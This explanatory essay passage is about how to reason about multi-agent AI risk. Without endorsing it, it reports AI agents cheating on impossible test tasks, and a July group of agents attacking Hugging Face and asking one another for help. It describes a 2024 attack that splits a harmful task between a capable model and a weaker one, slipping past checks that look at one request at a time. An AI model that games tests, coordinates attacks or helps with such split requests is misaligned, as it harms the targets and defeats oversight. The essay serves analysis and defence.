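One error is to credit a loose group with a single will. Someone who thinks that "the swarm" decided to attack Hugging Face may look for a leader to remove or negotiate with, but no agent in the July group could make commitments for the others. Talking about what the swarm wanted can also lead people to stop looking for causes too early. OpenAI could reduce its agents' reasons to cheat by removing impossible tasks from the tests, but the image of a hostile hive distracts people from that. It may also shift blame away from the company, as Grinbaum warned.

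An article from the Foundation for American Innovation instead calls the incident a "normal accident", the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 term for accidents that arise when small failures interact in complex systems. The article also mentions the comparison with a program that Robert Tappan Morris released onto the internet in 1988. The program was supposed to spread quietly, but it kept copying itself onto computers that already had it and slowed thousands of them down, without any intent or common plan among the copies.

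The image of an accident draws attention to how people design and connect their systems, which the hive image tends to hide. But it can make the agents seem too passive. The copies of Morris's worm followed fixed rules, while the July agents devised new plans, which an investigator who looked only for faulty equipment would miss.

The opposite error is to overlook a danger to or from a group because each member looks harmless. When London's Millennium Bridge opened in 2000, people walking across it made it sway sideways. They adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which made it sway more, and the authorities soon closed it. In later tests, the swaying stayed small until about 160 people were on one section, then grew rapidly. Examining how one person walks would not have revealed the problem.

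Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, found a similar problem among AI agents that shared a limited resource. In each round, every agent decided whether to request one unit from a system with a fixed capacity. The agents formed factions, which the researchers called tribes, and often did worse than they would have by tossing coins. More capable agents made the system fail more often.

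Suppose, for example, that ten agents share a system that can handle five requests per round. If each agent tosses a coin to decide whether to make a request, the system will be overloaded in about 38% of rounds. Now suppose they all follow the same sensible-looking rule: make a request if there was spare capacity last round, and wait if there was an overload. After a quiet round, all ten make requests and overload the system. Then they all wait, leaving it empty, and the cycle repeats. The system is overloaded in half of all rounds and unused in the rest, although no agent has broken a rule or wants the system to fail.

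A malicious user can exploit this blind spot. In 2024 Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt showed that people could divide a harmful task between two models. A capable model that would refuse the whole task did the parts that were difficult but looked innocent, and a weaker model with fewer restrictions did the rest. Together the models completed harmful tasks far more often than either did alone. A company that checked each request separately could have approved every one it saw.

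The lack of a single will is no reason to expect less harm from a group of agents. The July agents had no single will, but they attacked together. A safety test on one isolated agent would have missed the danger, because no other agent would have been there to answer its request for help.
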